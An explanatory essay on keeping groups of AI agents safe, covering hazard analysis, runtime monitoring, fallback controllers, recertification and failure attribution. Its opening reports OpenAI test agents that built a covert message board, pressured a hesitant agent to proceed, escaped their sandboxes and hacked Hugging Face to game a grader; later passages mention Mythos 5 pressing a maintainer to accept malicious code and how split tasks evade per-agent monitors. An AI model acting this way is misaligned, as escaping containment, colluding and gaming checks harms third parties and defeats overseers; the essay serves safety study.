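In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access and had to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of what followed, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company ran the test without several safeguards that its public products use, to measure the models' full abilities. The monitors that read other models' reasoning for signs of misconduct were not running either. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so some may have been impossible.

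OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but agents in separate sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. During training in May, an agent used this service to leave a note asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. The agents' activity caused the service to fail, and OpenAI cleared the board when it rebuilt the service in early July. The leaders responsible for the response did not recognise the board's significance, and the tests resumed. On 8 July the agents created another board.

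METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the incident with Redwood Research, another research group. METR (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents divided up the work and used one another's discoveries to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. When one agent hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission and continued.

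Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI describes agents that took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data, though Anderson, writing on the day OpenAI published its findings, knew of no agent that had tried to stop the group.

It is unclear how much the group changed its members' behaviour. Anderson argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been easier to influence. Even so, contact with others made them more capable, because they could use methods they had not discovered themselves. The unsolved tasks also seem to have been important, since they made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board during the incident.

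OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and limited internal data. The agents did not affect OpenAI's customer data, but they gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. None of this raised their scores. Most already had the right answer but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

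OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to obtain rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. It named the search for solutions online as a main cause. METR put less emphasis on stealing answers and concluded that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand the grader. The independent review covers only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what happened in training and of how OpenAI responded to earlier warnings therefore comes mostly from the company.

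A hazard analysis that followed every connection between the sandboxes might have shown that agents could leave messages for one another. Blocking those messages would have made cooperation much harder, but a single agent could still have broken out through an unknown flaw in the package service.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors. Alerts also help only if people act on them. On 27 June staff investigated an alert and traced it to the evaluation and its message board, but advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that this alert was one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

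In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT models could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. That is a large improvement for one agent but may not be enough for a group. If one agent in ten would otherwise attempt an attack, a hundredfold reduction would lower this to one in 1,000. Among 1,200 independent agents, there would still be a 70 per cent chance of at least one attempt. If that attempt succeeded, the agent could tell the others how to do it.

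### Comparing the failures

Most of the failures had more than one mechanism.

| Failure | Race | Feedback | Common cause | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market, 2010 | No | Selling raised volume, which sped up selling | One price fall made many firms pause | Not in the regulators' account |
| AWS address record | An old plan replaced a new one | No | Many services needed the same record | No |
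| AWS recovery | Health checks ran before network settings arrived | Retries and repeated checks added load | The database outage made many leases expire | No |
| OpenAI agents | No | Shared discoveries helped more agents to join in | Many copies of one model shared a service | Yes |

In the first three cases, the programs followed their rules, and the harm came from how those rules interacted. Engineers could have written the rules into a model, although on the stock market no single firm knew all of them. OpenAI's agents had learned behaviour that their developers had not written down and did not want. An OpenAI team noticed some of it in late May, when an agent used the message board and others reached the internet without permission. But the company found only after the incident that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during training. Engineers could have used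 model checking to examine what the sandboxes allowed, but they would still have needed experiments to find out what the agents would try.

Every case also involved a precaution that contributed to the failure. Trading firms' pauses removed buyers from the market, AWS's spare enactors made the race possible, and its health checker removed working machines. OpenAI had provided the package service partly to reduce direct contact with the internet. These precautions weren't necessarily mistakes. A single enactor, for example, could have broken down and stopped all updates. But a model or test that left out the precautions would have missed much of what went wrong. A precaution's effect also depends on how it works with others. The futures exchange's five-second pause stopped all E-Mini trading at once and seems to have helped, whereas the firms' separate pauses left sellers with fewer buyers.

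Common ownership did not prevent failure either, since AWS and OpenAI each controlled all the agents that started the trouble.

These cases cannot show how often groups of agents fail. They are well known because they were serious and left detailed records, and nobody has counted the comparable systems that ran without trouble. The two AWS failures had the same trigger, so they are not independent evidence of frequency. INSEAD Knowledge mentions other flash crashes in 2013 and 2019, so the 2010 crash was not unique, but these examples don't establish a rate either.

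Failures that outsiders notice are also more likely to be published. AWS's customers could see that its services were down. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced a breach and the two companies had compared evidence. A similar failure that stayed inside one company might never become public. Published cases also leave out faults that engineers found and repaired before deployment, so they cannot show how often verification works.

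The mix of mechanisms in these cases is an equally unreliable guide to how common each mechanism is. Feedback's appearance in three of the four cases does not show that it causes three-quarters of all failures. Even a random sample of four would have a 24 per cent chance of missing a mechanism that causes 30 per cent of failures.

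## Can developers foresee the harmful effects?

More than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers had warned in print that groups of AI agents could act together in dangerous ways. They did not predict that OpenAI's package service would become a message board, or that an attack would follow in July. Whether developers can foresee harm therefore depends on how specific the forecast must be. They may know that a type of failure is possible, that their own system is prone to it, or when it will happen.

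The difficulty of foreseeing that robots will block a warehouse corridor depends greatly on how specific the prediction must be. Programmers have known since the 1960s that two processes can each wait forever for the other. Finding out whether a particular fleet will block the corridor requires analysing the robots' rules. Predicting when it will happen would require knowing every robot's route and speed in advance.

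### Listing the parts that can fail

Hazard analysis is a structured, pre-deployment search for ways a system could cause harm. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), one of the most common methods, analysts list how each part of the system could fail, what would cause the failure and what effects it would have. They score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

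On five-point scales, a robot whose battery dies in the corridor might score 3 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 1 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 6. A sensor that reports occupied cells as empty might score 5, 2 and 4, which multiply to 40, so engineers would deal with the sensor first. But the list of failures may omit a cleaning robot and a shelf robot waiting for each other, because no part of either robot has failed.

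The same gap can destroy a spacecraft. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The sensors correctly detected the vibration, and the software, following its rules, treated it as touchdown and switched off the thrusters. The craft was still 40 metres above the surface, according to slides from the systems-engineering society INCOSE.

### Looking for unsafe commands

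In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts start from the harm and identify which commands could lead to it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps, which an analyst could apply to the corridor as follows.

The first step is to define the losses the owner wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The losses here are damaged robots and late shelves. Two robots in one cell could damage each other, and a robot that cannot leave the corridor could make a shelf late.

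The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback each controller receives. The fleet software sends shelf robots on trips, and each robot controls its own motors using its sensors. Another company's software directs the cleaning robot. Only the floor manager has authority over both kinds of robot, but the manager receives no signal when the corridor is blocked. Developers can see this weakness in the diagram before they consider any particular failure.

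The third step is to find unsafe control actions. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the command "back out", which westbound robots should follow when they meet an eastbound one, they give:

| Problem with the command | Example in the corridor | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The westbound robot stays where it is | Blocked corridor |
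| Given when it is unsafe | The robot reverses into another robot | Collision |
| Wrong time or order | The robot waits ten minutes before reversing | Blocked corridor |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The robot stops with one cell still to clear | Blocked corridor |

The fourth step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. A westbound robot might stay where it is because its sensor mistakes the other robot for a wall. The cleaning robot would stay because its maker never gave it a right-of-way rule.

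The robots can also deadlock without a newcomer. If two westbound shelf robots enter one behind the other and meet an eastbound robot, the front robot should back out, but the rear robot occupies the cell behind it. The rear robot has not met an eastbound robot, so its rule does not require it to reverse. All three wait forever, although the rule worked for two robots.

The owner could turn these scenarios into a safety requirement, for example that a gate must let robots enter from only one end at a time and wait for the corridor to empty before it changes direction. A physical gate would also work for new robots as long as they keep moving, but it would not help if the cleaning robot stopped in the corridor to recharge.

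STPA would reveal the problem with the cleaning robot only if the analyst included such a robot, or at least asked what would happen if a robot lacked the rule. Doing either is harder in the federated and open settings that Reid and colleagues describe, because an analyst can write "another company's agent" on the diagram without knowing what commands that agent will give.

### Which method finds more?

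Experiments support STPA, but not by a wide margin. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students derive safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Three groups of seven each used a different method on each system. One of the three methods was fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it.

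| Method | Average share of requirements | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA and took 23 per cent longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call each method's share of the requirements its recall, but the three shares add up to 100 per cent, so they measure how the students' requirements were divided among the methods, not what proportion of the real dangers each method found. The comparison is also based on only nine group sessions by people with little experience of safety analysis.

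Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* to a car's collision-avoidance system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. After matching equivalent hazards, the researchers counted 30 distinct ones, 11 found only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA. (A diagram in the paper shows nine found only by STPA, apparently because two broader STPA hazards each matched two from FMEA.) The researchers concluded that the methods gave similar results.

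Two of the hazards that only STPA found involved interactions between components, whereas none of those unique to FMEA did. STPA's supporters would predict this difference, but two hazards are very little evidence. The stronger finding is that a team using either method alone would have missed at least a quarter of the known hazards.

The two methods together probably missed some hazards. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two independent counts, and the same calculation gives about 38 hazards here, eight more than the researchers found. The true number may well be higher, because hazards that are hard to find with one method are often hard to find with the other.

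Developers can combine the methods, as Waymo reported doing in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). They can also extend FMEA beyond physical parts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version for AI that includes communication failures and emergent collective behaviour. Analysts who use this version are prompted to look for such behaviour, but they still have to work out what form it would take in their own system.

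Both experiments show that structured searches find many plausible hazards. Neither compared its list with later accidents, so the share of actual accidents that the searches would have predicted is unknown.

### Hazard analysis for AI agents

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to an office agent that can read a calendar, change events and send email. In their example, a user books a sensitive medical appointment at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why. All three tools work properly, and the harm comes from using them together.

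Doshi and colleagues asked what each affected person valued and treated the opposite as a loss, so the user's wish for privacy became the loss "private information leaks". From this they derived a rule that no email may contain event details private to someone other than the recipient. An automatic search of a formal model of the agent quickly found a leak without such rules but found none with them, in runs up to a fixed length. They had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

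In a larger study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to model the organisation around a coding agent that can change internal software at a typical AI company. They chose STPA over FMEA because FMEA is less suited to dangers that arise from interactions. Their model had three controllers (the safety team, the engineers and the agent) and eight hazards, including safeguards that no longer matched the agent's abilities.

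One unsafe action in the analysis was telling the agent to stop only after it had done harm. The command could be late because the alert was delayed or because staff recognised the danger but needed time to get approval. OpenAI's intervention in July 2026 came too late for a different reason. Staff had investigated an alert in June and decided that the test could continue. The analysis had identified the right general kind of weakness, although "too late" is broad enough to fit many accidents.

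Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could draw the boundaries differently and find different hazards. They had no access to a real company's operations, so they could not confirm that any of the hazards they found occurred in practice, though a company using the method on its own system could check.

The work also grows quickly with the number of connections. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that a system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios. If 100 agents could each give one command to every other agent, the same ratios would produce about 158,000 loss scenarios. Analysts can reduce this number by grouping agents, but only if the agents are alike in every way that matters.

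Language models can help list hazards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through a checklist of unsafe actions. But a model may miss the same dangers as the agents it is analysing. Using one also introduces new dangers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found, for example, that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

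### Were the incidents anticipated?

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues chose open-ended attacks to discover "unknown unknowns", failures that nobody had thought to look for.

Anderson thinks less was unknown. He discusses three incidents and writes that "none of this was unanticipated." The first is OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. In the second, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the third, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group used Claude to split an espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks that other Claude agents then carried out.

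His main evidence is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025), published by his employer, the Cooperative AI Foundation. It distinguishes three failure modes. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate in competitive settings where people do not want them to, such as markets.

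Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Four concern private information, networks that spread errors, pressures in training and selection, and feedback that destabilises a group. The others are difficulty in making commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and new security threats. The categories fit the documented incidents to varying degrees:

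| Incident | Failure mode | Closest risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market, 2010 | Conflict, loosely | Destabilising feedback |
| AWS outage, 2025 | Miscoordination | Spreading errors and destabilising feedback |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | None | Security threats |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Collusion, loosely | Emergent goals or abilities |
| Mythos 5 in the UK test, 2026 | Collusion, loosely | Security threats |

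OpenAI's agents were working on separate tests, not competing in a market, so their behavior counts as collusion only if the term covers all unwanted cooperation, as Anderson uses it. The espionage agents fit none of the three modes, because they cooperated just as their operator wanted. The three modes therefore don't cover every incident.

Almost any failure of a group would match at least one of the seven risk factors, so a match is weak evidence of foresight. The stock-market crash does not count as a successful prediction, because it had happened 15 years earlier and Hammond and colleagues cite research on it. They also did not present their categories as forecasts. They warn that the risk factors may overlap or be incomplete, and call for new methods to detect how and when the risks arise.

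*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which Anderson also cites, provides better evidence. It warned of rogue swarms and of attacks that divide a harmful task among agents. The second warning was specific enough that it could have proved wrong, and it closely describes the espionage campaign. So the claim that developers do not foresee harmful effects is mistaken if it means that nobody had identified these types of failure, though individual developers may not have read the warnings.

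Knowing the type of harmful effect did not show developers which systems were prone to it. As Anderson describes them, neither warning identified a shared package service as the place where isolated agents would come into contact. Hammond and colleagues had recommended testing models in groups for dangerous capabilities, but 18 months later developers still published very few such tests.

The disagreement with Shapira and colleagues is therefore mostly about detail. The security advice for OpenClaw, the software they used, already warned against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent, so someone had foreseen that type of danger. It is less likely that anyone had listed the specific case of an agent disabling its own email to protect a stranger's secret.

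### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason why even careful developers might miss such details. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled one, events follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to understand what is happening.

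He also argued that safety devices can make such systems more dangerous by adding interactions. For example, Amazon's spare enactors made its address-record failure possible. He did not expect better management to solve the problem either. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, but tightly coupled systems need everyone to follow central orders immediately, and he doubted that one organisation could do both.

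A blocked warehouse corridor is loosely coupled, since the robots wait while somebody moves one. The futures market in 2010 was tightly coupled, because trading programs reacted to one another within seconds. Developers can use Perrow's argument to recognise a system that is prone to surprises, but not to predict what the surprises will be. They can then add slack, as the exchange did with its five-second pause.

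Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others replied by studying organisations that seemed to have both of the features Perrow described but few serious accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, had people check one another's work and rewarded staff for reporting their own mistakes. On a carrier, decisions followed the usual chain of command in quiet periods, but when operations became intense they passed to whoever knew most. This suggested that an organisation could combine central control with improvisation after all.

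Perrow offered no precise measure of complexity or coupling, so the labels are easy to apply after an accident. His critics chose to study organisations that had succeeded, and a few decades of success may partly reflect luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better, even though no accidental nuclear war had occurred.

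The OpenAI incident partly supports the reliability researchers, because staff saw warning signs and could have stopped the test. But carrier crews repeat similar operations thousands of times with equipment they know well. A company testing a new model has much less experience recognizing signs of danger.

### Too few near misses on record

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, can provide some of that experience. Suppose a warehouse has a serious accident in one shift in 10,000 and a near miss in one in 100. After 1,000 shifts, the owner has about a 10 per cent chance of having seen an accident, but can expect to have seen about ten near misses. These are useful if they share causes with the accidents, but the owner would learn little about accidents in the corridor from ten minor bumps at the loading dock.

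Aviation has collected safety reports since 1976 through a confidential system that NASA runs. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person involved reports them within ten days. There is no comparably established system for AI agents. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories, so it is likely to miss faults that companies notice and fix privately.

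OpenAI also had near misses before the attack. In May, two months earlier, its agents had used the package service as a message board. If other companies had known this in June, they could have checked whether their own sandboxes shared a similar service. But OpenAI's researchers did not publicly describe their agents' hidden coordination until 5 August, a day after the UK institute announced that copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated between test runs. Companies may have exchanged private warnings earlier, but outside researchers could not learn from them.

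This lack of data also makes it hard to decide which hazards matter most. Carlucci and colleagues refused to rank theirs, because estimating likelihood would require incident histories and monitoring records that only developers hold. They suggest that developers publish summary figures, such as the time between an alert and a response, and show the full records to an auditor in confidence.

Better reporting would mainly help developers learn which systems are prone to a failure and why. It would be a less reliable guide to how often the failure happens, since reports may rise because the danger has grown or because people are more willing to report. Even an accurate rate is little help in predicting when a failure will happen, since an accident that happens in one shift in 10,000 could happen tomorrow or not for decades.

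Developers can sometimes foresee a failure better when it has a measurable threshold. For the price swings caused by household batteries, the threshold is 2,000 batteries. If 1,800 were connected and 50 more were added each week, a grid operator that knew the threshold could tell it had about a month to act. But to know the threshold, it would have to know how strongly each battery responds to the price, and a software update could change that overnight.

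## How can a system stay verified when its agents keep changing?

A proof, a test result or a hazard analysis applies to one configuration, and a group of agents may change configuration within a day. Owners replace the language model behind an agent, reword its instructions or give it new tools. Its memory fills up as it works. Other companies' agents change without notice, and so do prices, regulations and customers. Reid and colleagues add that some agents can extend their own reach during a job, for example by following a counterparty's link to an outside service that nobody considered when approving the system.

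Changing an agent's model can undermine a safety argument in ways that ordinary tests would miss. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In theory, no bidder can do better than by bidding its true value for the item. One language model did this in all 30 of its auctions. Another usually came close but bid its true value in only 3.3 per cent of its trials. With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so a test of that outcome would have shown no difference between them. But an operator whose safety argument assumed that agents bid their true values could no longer rely on it after switching from the first model to the second.

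Changes can also happen in the middle of a job. Khan, whose flight agent booked an outdated travel date, describes a similar fault in which an agent plans to use a tool that disappears from the shared list before the agent acts.

### Retesting after every update

If 50 companies each run one agent in a marketplace and update it once a month, at different times, the marketplace changes about every 15 hours (730 hours ÷ 50 = 14.6). If the operator wants 299 clean runs after each change, to support a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, and each run lasts twelve hours, every update requires 3,588 hours of running. To keep up, the operator would need about 246 copies of the whole marketplace running continuously (3,588 ÷ 14.6).

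More computers would not solve the problem, because every set of runs takes at least twelve hours. If the companies update at random times, there is a 56 per cent chance that another update will arrive before the results do.

The operator could instead make everyone update on the same day each month. Five copies would then be enough. But urgent security fixes might wait weeks, and if the tests failed, any of 50 simultaneous changes could be the cause. In an open environment, nobody has the authority to set such a date.

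### Testing only what a change can affect

Change-impact analysis reduces retesting by tracing what depends on the changed part. Engineers map which agents exchange messages, share data or use the same equipment. When one agent changes, they follow its connections outwards and retest only what they reach. If an update in the marketplace can affect only the four agents that deal with the updated one, and a run with that group of five takes an hour, 299 runs after each update would keep about 20 copies of the group in use.

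A modular argument can save even more work. It treats each agent's assumptions and guarantees as a contract, as in the assume-guarantee proofs for the corridor robots. If a new version still meets its contract, every proof that relied on the contract remains valid. A shelf robot could get a completely new route planner without new collision tests, provided it still enters only empty cells.

Both methods are unsound if the map or the contracts leave something out. For example, a map of OpenAI's sandboxes that omitted their package service would have shown no path between the agents. A shared model is also easy to overlook. If ten agents use the same model, a supplier's update to it changes all ten at once, even if they never communicate.

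An improvement to one agent can break an assumption that nobody wrote down. Suppose two robots travel one behind the other at 2 metres a second, and both can brake at 1 metre per second squared. If the rear robot starts braking a tenth of a second after the front one, it needs a gap of only 0.2 metres to avoid a collision. Fitting the front robot with brakes twice as strong helps it avoid obstacles, but also shortens its stopping distance from 2 metres to 1. The rear robot then needs a gap of 1.2 metres, so the pair is less safe if it still follows at 0.2 metres.

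Small changes can also add up. With 1,500 of the household batteries described earlier, disturbances in the price die away. An update might make each battery respond 50% more strongly. Each one would still push the price towards normal, and engineers who analysed a single installation would find almost no effect. But once 1,000 batteries had the update, the price swings would no longer die away. Engineers would have caught the problem at the first installation if the contract had set a numerical limit on each battery's response, but not if it had only required each battery to push the price towards normal.

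### Checking the rules while the system runs

In runtime monitoring, a separate program, the monitor, tracks what the system is doing and reacts when the system breaks a rule. The monitor does not predict what a changed system will do.

Engineers begin with a precise rule. For the company travel system it might be that an agent may pay for a trip only if a manager has approved it since the last change to the trip, and that each approval covers one payment. They translate the rule into an automaton, a small machine with a few states that moves between them as events occur:

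| Current state | Manager approves | Trip changes | Agent requests payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid approval | Approved | No valid approval | Violated |
| Approved | Approved | No valid approval | No valid approval |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Next, engineers connect the automaton to the events it needs. The travel software reports approvals, changes and payment requests, and the monitor ignores everything else, including the agent's reasoning. Suppose a manager approves a trip, the traveller then changes the date, and the agent requests payment. The automaton moves from "no valid approval" to "approved", back to "no valid approval", and then to "violated".

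The monitor's last step is to respond. Because it checks the request before any money moves, it can block the payment and ask the manager again. For other rules, it might correct a message, pause the agent or alert a person. A monitor that reads only a log of completed payments could only report the mistake.

After each event, a monitor reports one of three verdicts: "violated" if nothing later could make the run comply, "satisfied" if nothing later could make it break the rule, and "undecided" otherwise. The monitor can never report "satisfied" for the payment rule while the system keeps running, since the next payment might break it. For the requirement that a traveller eventually gets a ticket, the monitor can report "satisfied" but never "violated".

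Some liveness rules, such as "every request eventually gets a reply", can never be declared satisfied or violated while the system is running. No matter how long a monitor watches, a reply to a waiting request might still come, and a future request might never get one. Engineers can set a deadline, as testers do. They can also judge the rule when the job ends, which suits agents that carry out finite plans. Dantas and colleagues define the safety of a plan this way.

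Monitoring avoids the state explosion that limits model checking, because it checks only the run that occurs. *Agents and Robots for Reliable Engineered Autonomy*, a review by the organisers of the AREA 2020 workshop, recommends combining the two for this reason. Engineers could prove what they can before release, then monitor whether the assumptions behind the proof still hold.

Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent. But Dantas and colleagues found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

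Albayaydh and Zhao placed a monitor between negotiating agents to check each message against the rules before delivery. This made the outcomes more consistent for both models they tested. Such a monitor can reject an offer made out of turn, but it could not have detected the dishonest bids in the auctions, because each bidder's valuation of the item was private.

As with the divided tasks described earlier, a monitor on each agent can miss harm that several cause together. If purchases above $10,000 need approval, three agents can each buy $4,000 of parts for the same project without triggering their monitors. A shared monitor that added up the purchases would stop the third, but it would need data linking all three. Some rules also depend on the order of events, which can be unclear. If two machines' clocks differ by two seconds, a payment stamped one second after an approval may have come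 first. When agents belong to different companies, someone must also persuade those companies to share their records. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces collect such data centrally and pause trading when too many agents start to act alike.

Monitors need maintenance too. If the owner gives the travel agent a new tool that issues vouchers, money can leave the company without a "payment" event, and a monitor that checks only for that event will miss it.

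### A simple controller in reserve

When a monitor detects danger, the system needs a safe way to respond. In many machines, engineers pair a complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that they can verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine, but a switch hands control to the simple one at the last moment when it can still keep the machine safe.

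Engineers need to know the latest point at which a system can switch safely. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes a driverless freight train whose controller calculates, every tenth of a second, where the train would stop if it kept its present acceleration for one more cycle and then braked. At a steady 22 metres a second, the train covers 2.2 metres in that cycle and another 242 metres while braking at 1 metre per second squared. A switch therefore has to hand over control at least 244 metres before the point the train must not pass. The train also has a more cautious mode for when its position estimate is too uncertain, in which it slows to 8 metres a second and can then stop within about 33 metres.

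With this arrangement, the proof covers only the switch, the brakes and the simple controller, so the owner can replace the complex controller every week without repeating the proof. But the proof still depends on the environment. If wet leaves halved the braking, the train would need about 486 metres to stop, and a switch set for 244 metres would act far too late.

A train alone on its track can usually stop safely. In a group, an agent that enters its own safe state can endanger others, as when a robot stops in a corridor or many trading firms pause at once. Engineers therefore have to check what happens if several agents enter their safe states together, which is likely if they share a faulty sensor or signal.

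Software agents rarely have anything as clear as a braking distance. As a fallback, they might save an email as a draft or hold a reservation without paying. This works for actions they can delay, but a held reservation can expire and a customer may need the email today.

### Renewing approval during operation

Systems are normally certified before they enter service. In the slides for their 2021 proposal, Eder and colleagues argued that this cannot work for agents that make and exchange plans while operating, and that such systems need to be validated and certified again at runtime.

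Eder and colleagues did not design a procedure for recertifying a system after its agents change. They list recertification among the reasons conventional methods are inadequate, but the method they propose mostly addresses another reason, the impossible number of tests. The coordinated testing described earlier could still help after an update, as well as before release. But a regulator would still have to decide what evidence justifies a new certificate, who assesses it, and what the system may do in the meantime. Eder and colleagues also point out that tests on simulated hardware count towards certification only if engineers can justify trusting the simulation, and that justification may become outdated.

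*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) goes somewhat further, with three stages of modelling and testing that developers can revisit in any order. They start with a rough model of the system and its use, and refine it with each round of tests. Eventually the model should be accurate enough to assure people that the system will behave as expected. This seems plausible for a robot that learns slowly in one building, but in the marketplace that changes every 15 hours, the model might go out of date faster than the tests could improve it.

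Reid and colleagues also suggest that assessors could approve an agent's individual plans instead of the agent, or treat the agent like an apprentice who earns more responsibility as evidence accumulates. They note that the comparison is imperfect because nobody can punish an AI agent or hold it answerable. At least some of the evidence would also have to be gathered again if the owner changed the model.

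A more modest approach would be to issue a certificate with conditions that a monitor can check. The certificate for the batteries might allow up to 1,900 of them, provided none responds more strongly than the tested version. The operator could then refuse to connect the 1,901st without testing anything. This would work only for dangers for which someone had already calculated the limits.

### Finding the agent at fault

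When a changed system fails, its maintainers need to know what to repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Its dataset contains 184 failures from 127 groups of agents, and three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each.

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned failure into success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, they choose the earliest. To find it, they tried giving a language model the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step.

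Failure attribution has since become considerably more accurate. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one program turns each log into a graph showing which later work reused earlier results. A second program then traces the failure backwards through the graph, checking the original log as it goes. With Claude Opus 5, the method identified the right agent in 71.2 per cent of cases on algorithm-generated systems and the exact step in 55.2 per cent. It came within three steps in 84 per cent.

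The newer model seems to account for much of the gain. Opus 5 found the exact step in 46.4 per cent of cases from the raw log alone, and in 11 more of the 125 logs with the graph. Older models benefited more from structure. Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from about 21 to 48 per cent when Bakish and colleagues just grouped consecutive steps by the same agent.

The results were much worse on a carefully hand-designed system, which is probably closer to what companies use. On that system, the graph method found the exact step in 17 of 58 failures, no better than two earlier methods. An owner who automatically repaired agents based on the method's output would often change the wrong one, and would then have to verify each unnecessary change.

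Experts' labels can also be wrong, so researchers have begun to create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its developers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept those that then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the collection's single-agent runs because existing methods already identify nearly all the errors in them. The multi-agent runs remain a useful test, but inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and a run with exactly one error is simpler than many real failures.

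High scores can also result from where the labelled steps fall, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns. If 40 per cent of the labels in a collection fell on the second step, a program that always answered "step two" would score 40 per cent without reading anything. The paper therefore measures how much a method improves on guesses based on position.

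It also cites work arguing that the search for a single step to blame is often misconceived. When two robots block each other in the corridor, the run would have succeeded if either had waited outside. Under a rule that picks the earliest such step, the robot that entered first is at fault, although the corridor was empty at the time. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation and say that one can attribute such a failure only to the agents together. The useful repair is to change the right-of-way rule, which neither robot's log contains.

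When a failure involves agents from several companies, investigators may not have a complete log to search. Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign its agents' records and add them to a shared log that reveals any later alteration. A company then cannot change its account after a failure without detection, although its signature does not prove that the recorded events happened.

### Stopping agents that have started others

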